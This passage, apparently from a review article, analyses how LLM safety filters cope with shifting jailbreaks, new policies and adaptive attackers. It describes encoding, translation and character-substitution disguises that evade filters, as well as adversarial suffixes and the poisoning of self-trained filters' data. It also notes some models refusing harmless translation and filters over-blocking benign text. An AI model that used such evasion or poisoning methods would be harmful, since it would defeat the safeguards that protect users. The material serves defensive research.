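In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. It then learned from these one at a time. The median attack type took two updates to reach its best detection rate, and the slowest took 38. AdaptiveGuard learned role-play and other templates faster than Base64 and translation into Zulu.

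The experiment leaves out the hardest part of using the method, deciding how to label an unfamiliar prompt. Every prompt the filter learned from was a jailbreak. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that the distance test also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would produce about 955 correct flags and 35,000 false ones. An update that treated every flagged prompt as violating would mostly teach the filter to block unusual but harmless text.

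The false positive rate could be even higher in other settings. Yang, Fu and their team trained the filter only on prompts shorter than 100 characters, because Transurban's customers ask short questions. A harmless prompt that includes a long document might differ from those training prompts as much as an attack does.

Some results also suggest that training only on violating prompts made filters too strict. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the ordinary prompts was about 85%. When the team retrained all of the filter's weights instead of a small added set, F1 was 80%. Of the 954 prompts, 640 were unsafe, so if F1 has its usual meaning here, a filter that flagged everything would also score 80%. Updating only a small set of weights seems to have reduced the problem, but the team did not report false positive rates, which would show whether the filters had become too strict.

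Training on harmless examples with the same disguises should reduce this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose developers added role-play frames, encodings and other disguises to both harmful and harmless training prompts, so that the filter could not use the disguise to predict the label. This applies the two-sided approach of Luo and colleagues' encoding test to training. It prevents a filter from learning that all encoded text is dangerous, but the filter must still extract the request from the encoding.

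### Undoing the disguise

A defender can also leave the filter unchanged and convert the prompt back into a form the filter was trained on. The defender then doesn't need to retrain the filter or collect disguised examples.

Altered characters are the easiest disguise to undo. Some attackers insert invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes from another alphabet, which changes a classifier's input but not what a person reads. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) added a clean-up step to a Polish safety filter without retraining it. On altered text, the step raised the average F1 across five categories of harm by 6.9 points and prevented about two-thirds of the changes in the filter's decisions that the alterations had caused.

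The number of false positives that cleaning causes depends on how much text it changes. The best measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which are a different kind of classifier but face the same character changes. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human writers as AI, and removing the characters reduced that rate to 1.0%. For look-alike letters, a table of 47 replacements added no false positives on unaltered text. The much longer official Unicode list replaced 98.0% of the altered letters, compared with 61.8% for the table, but it increased false positives for four of the nine detectors. A safety filter could have similar trouble if its clean-up step replaced Cyrillic letters in ordinary Russian.

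*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which covers another AI-text detector, recommends cleaning text when the detector is in use but not during training. Cleaning the training data removes the altered examples from which the detector could learn to handle disguised text.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team as AdaptiveGuard, adds a separate decoding step for encoded and translated prompts. The system checks for Base64, Zulu and a simple letter-shift cipher, converts what it finds into plain English and passes the result to Llama Guard 3. Decoding alone raised the detection rate across ten attack types from 57.7% to 76.2%. Only three of the ten types involve encoded or translated text, so the improvement on those three must have averaged about 60 points if detection of the other seven did not change.

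The team did not list false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its combined score, which is √(detection rate × (1 − false positive rate)). The score was 75.88% for the original filter and 87.26% with decoding, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.1% in both cases. Training the filter on jailbreaks raised detection further, to 92.3% without decoding, but also raised the false positive rate to about 0.9%.

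Decoding appears to have almost no drawbacks in this test, but all 2,000 harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions, which presumably gave the decoder little to do. The test does not show what happens to harmless encoded files or harmless questions in Zulu. Decoding also works only for disguises the developers have listed, so text in a new cipher would reach the filter unchanged.

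Translation is less exact than decoding. With both decoding and extra training, DecipherGuard caught 98.7% of the Base64 attacks but only 76.3% of those in Zulu. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) reports that even the strongest models make translation errors, especially with languages far from English, such as Arabic and Chinese.

Translating text into English before filtering it can still work better than using a filter that does not know the language well. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares the two approaches on toxic comments in 17 languages. Translation gave a higher AUROC in 13 of the 16 languages where the alternative was a classifier trained on a different kind of data from the comments being tested. When the classifier was trained on the same kind of data, translation was better in only 3 of 7 languages. Translation helped most in languages with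 plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it is least useful for the rare languages that attackers have reason to choose. Some language models also refused to translate toxic comments.

These results do not include false positive rates at a working threshold, and toxic comments are simpler than jailbreaks. For filters that supervise AI agents, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) lists translation as a remedy that still needs testing. When instructions were not in English, the open models in the paper with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while the filters that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Translation would therefore have to reduce false positives for some filters and missed violations for others.

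A cautious defender might run the filter on both the original prompt and the converted one, and block the prompt if either scores above the threshold. A bad translation could not then hide a request the filter would have caught in the original. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts in each form, the combined false positive rate could be as high as 2%, and the defender would have to raise the thresholds to bring it back down.

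## Adapting a filter to new rules

After a policy change, a filter needs information that is not in its old labels or its traffic. A defender can supply this information by relabelling examples and retraining the filter, by moving the filter's threshold, or by giving the filter the new policy as text. Retraining takes the most work. Moving the threshold takes almost none, but it works for only some policy changes.

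### Relabelling and retraining

Reviewers can relabel examples under any rule they are able to apply, but much of the work is finding the affected examples. When Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, their annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch, or about 90 an hour when checking labels proposed by a language model. If a new rule changed the labels of 2,000 texts in a training set of 100,000, a reviewer working at the faster rate could relabel those texts in about 22 hours, but would need more than 1,100 hours to read the whole set to find them. Reviewers would also have to check the proposed labels carefully, because the model's labels for prompts matched the annotators' only 69.9% of the time. Using the old filter's labels would take less work, but they would only repeat the old rule.

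Retraining a model on one policy can also make it worse at applying others. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with SafeEditBench, which has 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy with only the unsafe part edited out. Annotators labelled the images under five written policies, from L1, which allows all of them, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. Piao and colleagues trained the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the labels of one policy at a time, then tested it on all five policies, giving it the text of each one. The scores are accuracy for L1, where no image breaks the policy, and F1 for the rest.

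| Training labels | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Every L1 label was "safe", so training on L1 taught the model to allow everything, whatever policy text it received. Training on L4 gained less than 3 points on L4 and lost 12 on L5. Training on L5 worked much better, gaining 14 points on L5 and losing at most 7 elsewhere. Those losses are milder than the "severe accuracy drops" that Piao and colleagues describe.

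Such losses don't harm a company with a single policy, but a company that serves customers with different rules, or that may want to reverse a change, might have to keep a separate filter for each policy.

### Moving the threshold

New thresholds were not enough for existing filters on FlexBench, because those filters' scores measured confidence and not severity. Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard to produce a severity score from 0 to 100:

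1. A language model scores each training text using written criteria, which divide the scale into five bands of 20 points, from benign to extreme.
2. A formula moves the scores of texts that the original dataset labelled safe into the range 0 to 40, and those of unsafe texts into the range 40 to 100. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a safe text and 82 for an unsafe one.
3. FlexGuard learns to produce the scores, along with a category and a written justification. Further training rewards it for choosing the right category and for getting close to the target score.

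The default thresholds are 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, but a defender with a few hundred labelled examples can tune them. The table gives F1 scores on FlexBench's prompts.

| Filter | Strict rule | Moderate rule | Loose rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
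| Doubao-1.8, given each rule in writing | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |

The tuned FlexGuard still scores about 7% lower under the loose rule than under the strict one, but violations are rarer under the loose rule, and that alone could cause a larger drop. The default thresholds also did well, and they need no labels from the new policy.

The test favours FlexGuard because its training scores are based on the same criteria as FlexBench's severity tiers. A company that defines severity differently will probably benefit less from FlexGuard.

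Even with a perfect severity score, adjusting the threshold can only make a filter stricter or more lenient. It can't make the filter start blocking one text and stop blocking another at the same time. Suppose policy A forbids text u and allows text v, while policy B does the opposite. If r is the severity score, enforcing policy A requires r(u) > r(v) and enforcing policy B requires r(v) > r(u), so no single score works for both.

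*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes two contrasting image policies. One, for social media, blocks pictures of identity cards and allows selfies. The other, for identity checks at a bank, blocks every picture that does not show an identity card or a bank card.

A company could partly avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each of FlexGuard's categories. For example, it could ban nearly all sexual content while staying lenient about violence. Separate thresholds would not help it ban imitations of living poets, because FlexGuard has no category for them and there is no reason to expect a poem's severity score to depend on whether the imitated poet is alive.

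### Turning a new rule into a new input

Giving a filter its policy as text changes what kind of shift a new rule causes. Let g(x, p) be 1 if policy p forbids text x, and 0 if it allows it. An ordinary filter receives only x, so when the company replaces p_old with p_new, the right label for the same input changes from g(x, p_old) to g(x, p_new), which is concept shift. A policy-conditioned filter receives the pair (x, p), so the new policy changes the inputs, but g stays the same.

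When a filter takes the policy as part of its input, a rule change causes covariate shift over policies instead of concept shift. For example, a poem in the style of a living poet is allowed under last year's policy but violates this year's. The poem paired with each policy is a different input, so both labels stay correct after the change, and only the distribution of inputs shifts.

The new policy was probably absent from the training data, so the overlap condition fails, as it does when the input includes a new target model. But a policy is more informative than a model's name, because a competent reader can often work out the right label from the policy. The practical question is whether a filter can do the same with policies it wasn't trained on.

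The conversion also requires the policy text to determine the label for each input. If reviewers become stricter about medical advice but nobody edits the policy, the same pair of input and policy (x, p) gets a new label, and the filter faces concept shift again.

Putting a policy in the prompt does not ensure that the filter will use it. If every training example comes with the same policy, the filter can learn to predict every label from the text it is classifying, without using the policy. To learn to use the policy, it needs training examples in which the policy varies and the label varies with it.

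### Text filters and unfamiliar policies

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from whatever policy it receives. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from, 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 with reasoning, and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner.

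These figures may make the filters look worse than they are. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were, but if there were ten and mistakes were independent, a filter that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. With five policies, it would need to be right only 85.7% of the time on each to get the same score.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, measured how much the variety of training policies matters. They wrote roughly 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined and reworded them into 40,000 policies. Each policy came with a simulated conversation that followed or broke it. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-4B after the same amount of training on different data. WildGuard's test set represents conventional harms.

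| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Conventional safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Conventional safety training barely helped with unfamiliar rules. Hoover and colleagues had added simple policies to the safety datasets, so including some policy text was not enough. Training on varied policies more than doubled the DynaBench score, but the score on conventional harms was 11.6 points lower than with safety training.

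The final 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard filter scored 73.1% on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, although it can accept custom categories. Many of DynaBench's rules are about business, such as not giving discounts. *SafePyramid* argues that following them is closer to following general instructions than to applying a safety policy.

A filter can also do well on DynaBench without basing its verdicts on the right rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took examples that violate a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, which made "safe" the right verdict. Qwen3-4B was then correct in 64% of cases, its version with written reasoning in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B in 36%. A company deletes a rule in the same way when it lifts a ban, so a filter like DynaGuard might often keep blocking content that the company now allows.

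The 64% may partly reflect how few violations Qwen3-4B caught. Its accuracy of 63.1% and F1 of 26.9% imply that it caught a violation in only about 7% of all test cases. If the rate includes examples that a model called safe both before and after the deletion, a filter that never flagged anything would score 100%. The comparison between DynaGuard and the reasoning model is sounder because, by the same calculation, DynaGuard caught violations in about 18% of cases and the reasoning model in about 21%, so catching more violations cannot explain DynaGuard's lower rate.

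On another benchmark, shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning model's accuracy stayed between 77% and 78%. Reordering the rules doesn't change the correct answers, so DynaGuard's drop is an ordinary failure under covariate shift, except that the shift is in the policy instead of the prompt.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent both failures in their filter, LPG. They avoided repeating the same list of rules in training, and they required the filter to name the rule a text violates. LPG also replaces most of its written reasoning with ten internal vectors, which makes it faster. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, barely above the 71.8% of DynaGuard, which is twice its size.

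### The same image under opposite policies

The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar policies comes from images. Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench, a set of 2,000 cases that covers 265 images and 28 policies. Each image appears with an average of 7.55 different prompts, and all but three of the images are allowed in some cases and violate the policy in others. A filter therefore cannot do well just by judging whether an image looks unsafe.

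The policies combine seven categories of risk with settings such as social media, medical education and gaming. Each prompt contains one policy per category, and an image counts as a violation if any of the seven policies forbids it. To produce the labels, three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate. A majority vote settled disagreements, and a program then applied each policy's rule to the facts. People who judged the cases without seeing these labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

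The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, requires a filter to get both sides of a flip right. It groups cases by image and target category, then pairs each case that the filter should block with each one that it should allow:

score for a group = pairs with both verdicts right / all pairs with opposite labels

Suppose a photograph has three cases to block and two to allow, which makes six pairs. A filter that gets two of the three and one of the two right has an accuracy of 60%, but it gets both cases right in only 2 × 1 = 2 of the six pairs, so it scores 33%. The final score is the average over all groups. A filter that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and independent coin flips score about 25% on average.

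Song and colleagues trained their own filter, PolicyShiftGuard, on 16 of the policies and held out the other 12. The "familiar" columns refer to the 16 training policies, which were not necessarily familiar to the other models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | F1, familiar | F1, held-out | Flips, familiar | Flips, held-out | Flips, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
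| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL's F1 is close to GPT-5.4's, but it almost never gets both sides of a flip right, so F1 alone is not enough to evaluate a filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse than random guessing at getting both sides right. Newer general models may do better than the ones in the table.

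PolicyShiftGuard's F1 fell by almost 20 points on the held-out policies, and its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78.3%. The held-out policies do not seem to be harder in themselves, since GPT-5.4 did equally well on both sets and Gemini 3 Flash did better on the held-out one. Most of PolicyShiftGuard's drop is therefore probably due to the policies being unfamiliar.

The flip score makes PolicyShiftGuard look more robust, because it fell by only 3.4 points. But the held-out flip score of 70.4% is slightly above the filter's accuracy, even though the score can never exceed accuracy within a group. The overall score can be higher because it gives every group equal weight and leaves out cases with no opposite partner. The filter must have done worse on images with many cases, or on cases that the score leaves out.

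### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard learned in two stages. It first trained on 3,000 examples in which the order and names of the policies varied, so that it could not rely on a rule's position. The second stage used 1,908 matched pairs. Both halves of a pair had the same image and target category, but one policy blocked the image and the other allowed it. Part of the training loss compared the two:

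pair loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block and s_allow are the filter's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is the gap between them required in training. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8. An alarming image raises both scores equally and leaves the loss at 0.8, so the filter can reduce the loss only by using the difference between the policies. Similarly, HaloGuard's developers trained it on both harmless and harmful disguised prompts, which prevents it from treating disguise alone as a sign of harm.

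Training on the pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter filter's average F1 only when it included the pair loss. The average was 72.9% after the first stage. Training on the pairs lowered it to 59.2% without the pair loss and raised it to 76.9% with the loss. The second stage also improved the flip score on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it on familiar policies from 83.1% to 73.8%.

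The held-out policies rearrange the same seven categories and recorded facts, so they are not entirely new. SafeEditBench is a more independent test because another team wrote its policies. PolicyShiftGuard scored 61.7% on it, while the general model it came from scored 48.7%. Piao and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts under a supplied policy, and their best score on SafeEditBench was 49.4%.

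*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, applies a related idea to text and images. The team edited rules, for example by adding an exemption, and relabelled the same content under the edited rules. The paper's benchmark includes 2,000 cases with changed rules. In half of them, the correct verdict differs from the one under the default policy, so a filter that ignored the change would score 50% at best. In the team's tests of changing policies, SingGuard with written reasoning averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

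### A comparable test for text

*SafePyramid* is the closest equivalent to PolicyShiftBench for text, although it does not use the flip score. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, and the model must identify exactly which rules are violated. At the easiest level, the model can judge each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest level keeps that structure but rewrites the policy around invented concepts, which the model has to learn from the policy.

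GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, identifying exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. The policies average about 20 rules, and a single mistake fails a case. If mistakes were independent, these scores would mean that the model judged roughly 97%, 95% and 90% of individual rules correctly. It may still have missed many violations, because a model gets credit for every rule that it correctly leaves out.

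The drop from 35.3% to 12.9% is the best available measure of how much an unfamiliar policy reduces a text filter's performance, because the rules depend on one another in the same way at both levels. An ordinary update would probably cause a smaller drop, because a company that bans, for example, imitations of living poets will describe the ban in familiar words.

### The cost of reading the policy

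Reading and reasoning about a policy for each item takes time. On PolicyShiftBench, written reasoning raised the average flip score of the general model Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it also increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. Reasoning does not always improve results. When Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B to reason before answering, its average F1 was 64.6%, compared with 76.9% for direct answers.

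OpenAI reduces computation by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. If these classifiers learned an old policy from labels, they may not pass on newly forbidden content. If they pass on only 10% of it, the whole system can catch at most 10%, however well Safety Reasoner applies the new policy. After a rule change, the defender therefore has to retrain the small classifiers too, or temporarily send everything on the affected subject to Safety Reasoner.

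*SingGuard* has a similar weakness in its hybrid mode, which gives an immediate verdict and reasons further only if its confidence is low. The immediate verdict takes the policy into account, but if the filter misapplies a new rule with high confidence, it will stop without reasoning further.

Policy text is most useful before reviewers have labelled enough examples to train a dedicated classifier. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests them for more complex risks. FlexBench's annotators reached 90 items an hour, and at that rate 20,000 labels would take about 220 hours. In the meantime, a company could enforce the new rule with a policy-conditioned filter and have reviewers label both the texts it flags and a sample of those it allows, so that the new classifier does not learn the filter's mistakes.

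## Attackers who respond to the filter

The methods for adapting a filter to new wording assume that future traffic will be the same whichever filter the defender installs. This assumption is reasonable for some shifts. If a chatbot becomes popular in Wales, Welsh questions will keep arriving whether or not the filter handles Welsh well. But if attackers write in Welsh because the filter handles it poorly, fixing that weakness will make them try something else.

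*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this problem in spam filtering. Spammers learned to fool the early filters, and when developers updated the filters, spammers found new tricks. Existing methods for handling changing data did not solve the problem because they allowed the data to change over time but not as "a function of the classifier itself".

### Games between a classifier and its users

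Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the attacker gains something when a malicious email gets through but loses something by altering it. The attacker looks for the alteration that would get the email through with the smallest loss, and uses it only if that loss is smaller than the gain. The classifier's designer then chooses a new classifier that takes this strategy into account.

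Suppose a harmful answer is worth 10 to an attacker, and two disguises would get past a filter, with drawbacks of 3 and 12 on the same scale. The attacker uses the first. If the defender trains the filter to catch it, the attacker gives up, because the second disguise's drawbacks outweigh the value of the answer. A filter can therefore deter an attack without catching every disguise. One drawback of a disguise is that it can make the answer worse, just as a spammer gains nothing from an email so altered that it no longer sells the product. This drawback is probably shrinking, since more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

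People with legitimate aims also respond to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. This number predicts success at school until parents start buying books to get their children in. In the paper's game, the school announces its rule first and families then respond. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to a family, so a family buys books to get in only if they cost less than 2.

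Suppose each book costs 0.05, so a family will buy up to 39 to get into a school, and the school wants children from homes that already have more than 100. If it requires 101 books, every family with at least 62 will get in. If it requires 140, only families that started with more than 100 will get in. Hardt and colleagues used spam reviews from a Brazilian social network to test a method that anticipates gaming in this way. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the costs were substantially wrong.

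Attackers' responses to a safety filter are hard to anticipate because nobody knows how much effort each way of disguising a request takes. Harmless users respond to the filter too. A nurse whose question about overdoses was refused may reword it, so new wording after a filter update is not always a sign of an attack.

### Retraining when the traffic responds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, avoid modelling people's motives. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from using a model with parameters θ. Strategic classification is a special case, in which people's costs and gains determine D(θ). Two kinds of model are of interest:

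- A stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that it causes, D(θ_stable), of any model tested on those same data. Retraining on these data returns the same model.
- An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model is tested on the data that it would itself cause.

A stable model may not exist. Suppose attackers send 100 harmful requests a week, posing as either novelists or students. Another 40 prompts a week in each style are harmless. The filter can recognize the style but not the harm, so it has to block or allow every prompt in a given style. Attackers use whichever style the filter allows, and pose as novelists if it treats both alike. Every week, the defender retrains the filter on the previous week's prompts, correctly labeled.

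| Week | Filter blocks | Attackers pose as | Harmful requests missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither style | Novelists | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | Novelists | Students | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | Students | Novelists | 100 | 40 |

Blocking novelists would have caused only 40 errors on the first week's data, the fewest possible, so the retrained filter blocks them. It makes 140 errors in the second week because the attackers have switched. Retraining on the second week's data makes them switch back, and the cycle continues. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example with the same alternation.

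The optimal filter here blocks both styles and makes 80 errors a week, all of them false positives. But retraining would undo it. With both styles blocked, the attackers pose as novelists, so the week's data contain no harmful requests in the student style and therefore no evidence that it needs blocking. The next filter then allows that style again.

Training on all past weeks, as Piet and colleagues did, helps for a while. After the second week, each style has 100 harmful examples and 80 harmless ones, so the filter blocks both styles. A week later, the student style has 100 harmful examples and 120 harmless ones, so the filter allows it again.

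Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which must be below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ how sharply the loss curves. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. The attackers in the example respond all at once to a change in the filter, so the theorem does not apply to them.

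*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews variants of retraining, including one that prevents large changes between successive models. But a stable filter can still perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model lead to the model with the highest loss on the data that results from deploying it.

### Two similar shifts with different damage

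An attacker who can choose any input will choose one that the filter gets wrong, so the filter's average accuracy may be a poor guide to the damage. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful role-play prompts. If a popular film inspires 1,000 harmful role-play prompts that are as varied as usual, the filter misses about 100. But if someone shares a role-play prompt that the filter misses, and 1,000 people send it with small changes, the filter may miss nearly all of them.

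Both changes are covariate shift because every text keeps its label. Role-play also becomes more common by the same amount in both, so a defender who reweighted old examples by type of prompt would predict 100 misses in each month. The type of shift is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

A high average catch rate is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But those attempts would also produce about 99 flags, so a defender who suspends accounts after a few flags could stop most such attackers early.

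The best reply to the objection is that most people who use jailbreaks probably copy them. Piet and colleagues distinguish novices, who use well-known jailbreaks, from experienced users, who follow the latest trends. Neither group needs to study the filter. Copying also spreads the same wording over days or weeks, which gives a filter time to learn it, and self-training worked well on Piet and colleagues' gradually changing data. But they built copying into the simulation that produced most of their jailbreaks, so their results do not show how common copying is.

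They also assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. People wrote the jailbreaks in this data to get past a different defence, the chatbots' own safeguards. Developers kept training their chatbots against known jailbreaks, and people voted for the prompts that still worked. The slow drift therefore reflects how people got around those safeguards in 2023. People might have changed their prompts much faster if a separate filter, updated every week, had been blocking them.

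The assumption is reasonable for casual users who copy public prompts, and for a filter that only records prompts for later review, since users get no sign of its decisions. It is much less reasonable for people with a strong motive and time to experiment, such as the testers hired to attack Anthropic's classifiers. It is also less reasonable for a filter with public weights, because an attacker can test prompts on a private copy without alerting anyone. Keeping a filter secret gives only limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues note, outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions.

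Even when most users copy existing jailbreaks, someone has to find each one first. That person may find it suddenly, in response to the filter, but its use then spreads gradually.

### Comparing two filters

A prompt tailored to one filter may get a very different score from another. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong tests whether this difference can reveal an attack. Leong optimized suffixes for 100 prompts against the DeBERTa filter, which scored 49 of the results as safe. Leong then compared these scores with those of Llama Guard 3 and raised an alarm if the gap between them was larger than 95% of the gaps on ordinary inputs.

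The comparison flagged 37 of the 49 prompts, or 75.5%. DeBERTa's own score monitor had almost always missed such attacks. When Leong added random suffixes of the same length instead, the comparison flagged only 6 of 49, so strange text alone does not explain the flags.

The second filter could be fairly similar to the first. Text-Moderation, which is built on the same language model as DeBERTa, flagged 46 of the 49 prompts, and adding Llama Guard raised the total to 48. The study included only four filters, so this does not prove that variety is unimportant. In a separate test on content that both filters judged harmful, the comparison flagged only 1 case in 50, but this matters little because either filter would have blocked that content.

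An attacker who knew about the comparison could reduce its value.

False alarms are a problem even without such an attacker. About 5% of ordinary inputs set off the alarm at this threshold, which would be 50,000 in a million prompts. A defender would need a stricter threshold, or could look for accounts that set off the alarm repeatedly.

### Corrupting the filter's own labels

Self-training gives attackers another opportunity, because anyone who can send prompts can add to the training data. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) showed that an attacker who manipulated 0.1% of the unlabelled examples could make a self-trained model give chosen test examples any label they wanted. Comparable attacks on labelled data required control of 1%.

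The experiments did not test safety filters, so the figure may not apply to them. If it does, an attacker would need to contribute about 1,000 prompts to a training set of a million, which is feasible for someone with a few accounts. Self-training did not corrupt Piet and colleagues' filter, but their data included no attempts to corrupt it.

An attack on a few chosen prompts would also be hard to notice. The filter's accuracy on an old test set might barely change, and people checking a random 1,000 of the new labels would expect to find only one manipulated example. The poisoning study found that existing defences were poorly suited to this kind of attack. A defender could limit how many training prompts come from any one account and have people review prompts that the old and new filters label differently.

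### A separate type or a second dimension

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, treat adversarial change as a special type of concept drift that affects only malicious examples, depends on the classifier in use, and is meant to make that classifier fail. They argue that general methods for handling drift ignore these features, and that an attacker may learn to evade the drift detector as well as the classifier.

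This is a good reason to treat such changes differently, but a weak reason to add a fourth type to covariate, label and concept shift. Those three types describe which part of p(x, y) changes, and none of Sethi and Kantardzic's three features determines whether the right label for a text has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list adversaries among the causes of dataset shift and warn against confusing causes with types.

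Responses to a classifier can produce every type of shift. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) analyse two of them in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*. If borrowers pay off debts to score better on a bank's model and actually become safer borrowers, p(x) changes while p(y|x) can stay fixed, which is covariate shift. If people copy the behaviour of a group that the model classifies favourably, that group grows, which is label shift as long as its make-up stays the same. The school example is concept shift when x is the number of books, because having 140 books at home predicts success less well once parents start buying them. More generally, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that using a model can change both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outcomes for a given input.

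Safety filters can face the same combinations:

| Type of shift | Would happen with any filter | Happens because of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chatbot becomes popular in Wales | Attackers write in Welsh because the filter misses it |
| Label shift | A news story leads to more harmful requests of the usual kinds | Harmful requests of the usual kinds increase because so many get through |
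| Concept shift | The company bans imitations of living poets | Attackers turn to a harmful use that the policy allows, and the company bans it |

Corrupted training labels also count as concept shift, because the labels the filter learned from no longer match the policy it has to apply.

Whether an adversary chose a shift is therefore a separate question from what type of shift it is. The answer is also a matter of degree, since one attacker may tailor a jailbreak to the filter and thousands of others may copy it without knowing the filter exists.

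A defender could measure how much attackers respond to the filter by running two different filters on randomly chosen halves of the chatbot's accounts. If the same new wording appears in both halves, it is probably not a response to either filter. If the halves start to differ, users are responding to the filters, although attackers with accounts in both halves would make the difference harder to detect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies the related problem of using a stream of data to detect changes caused by a model's own predictions.
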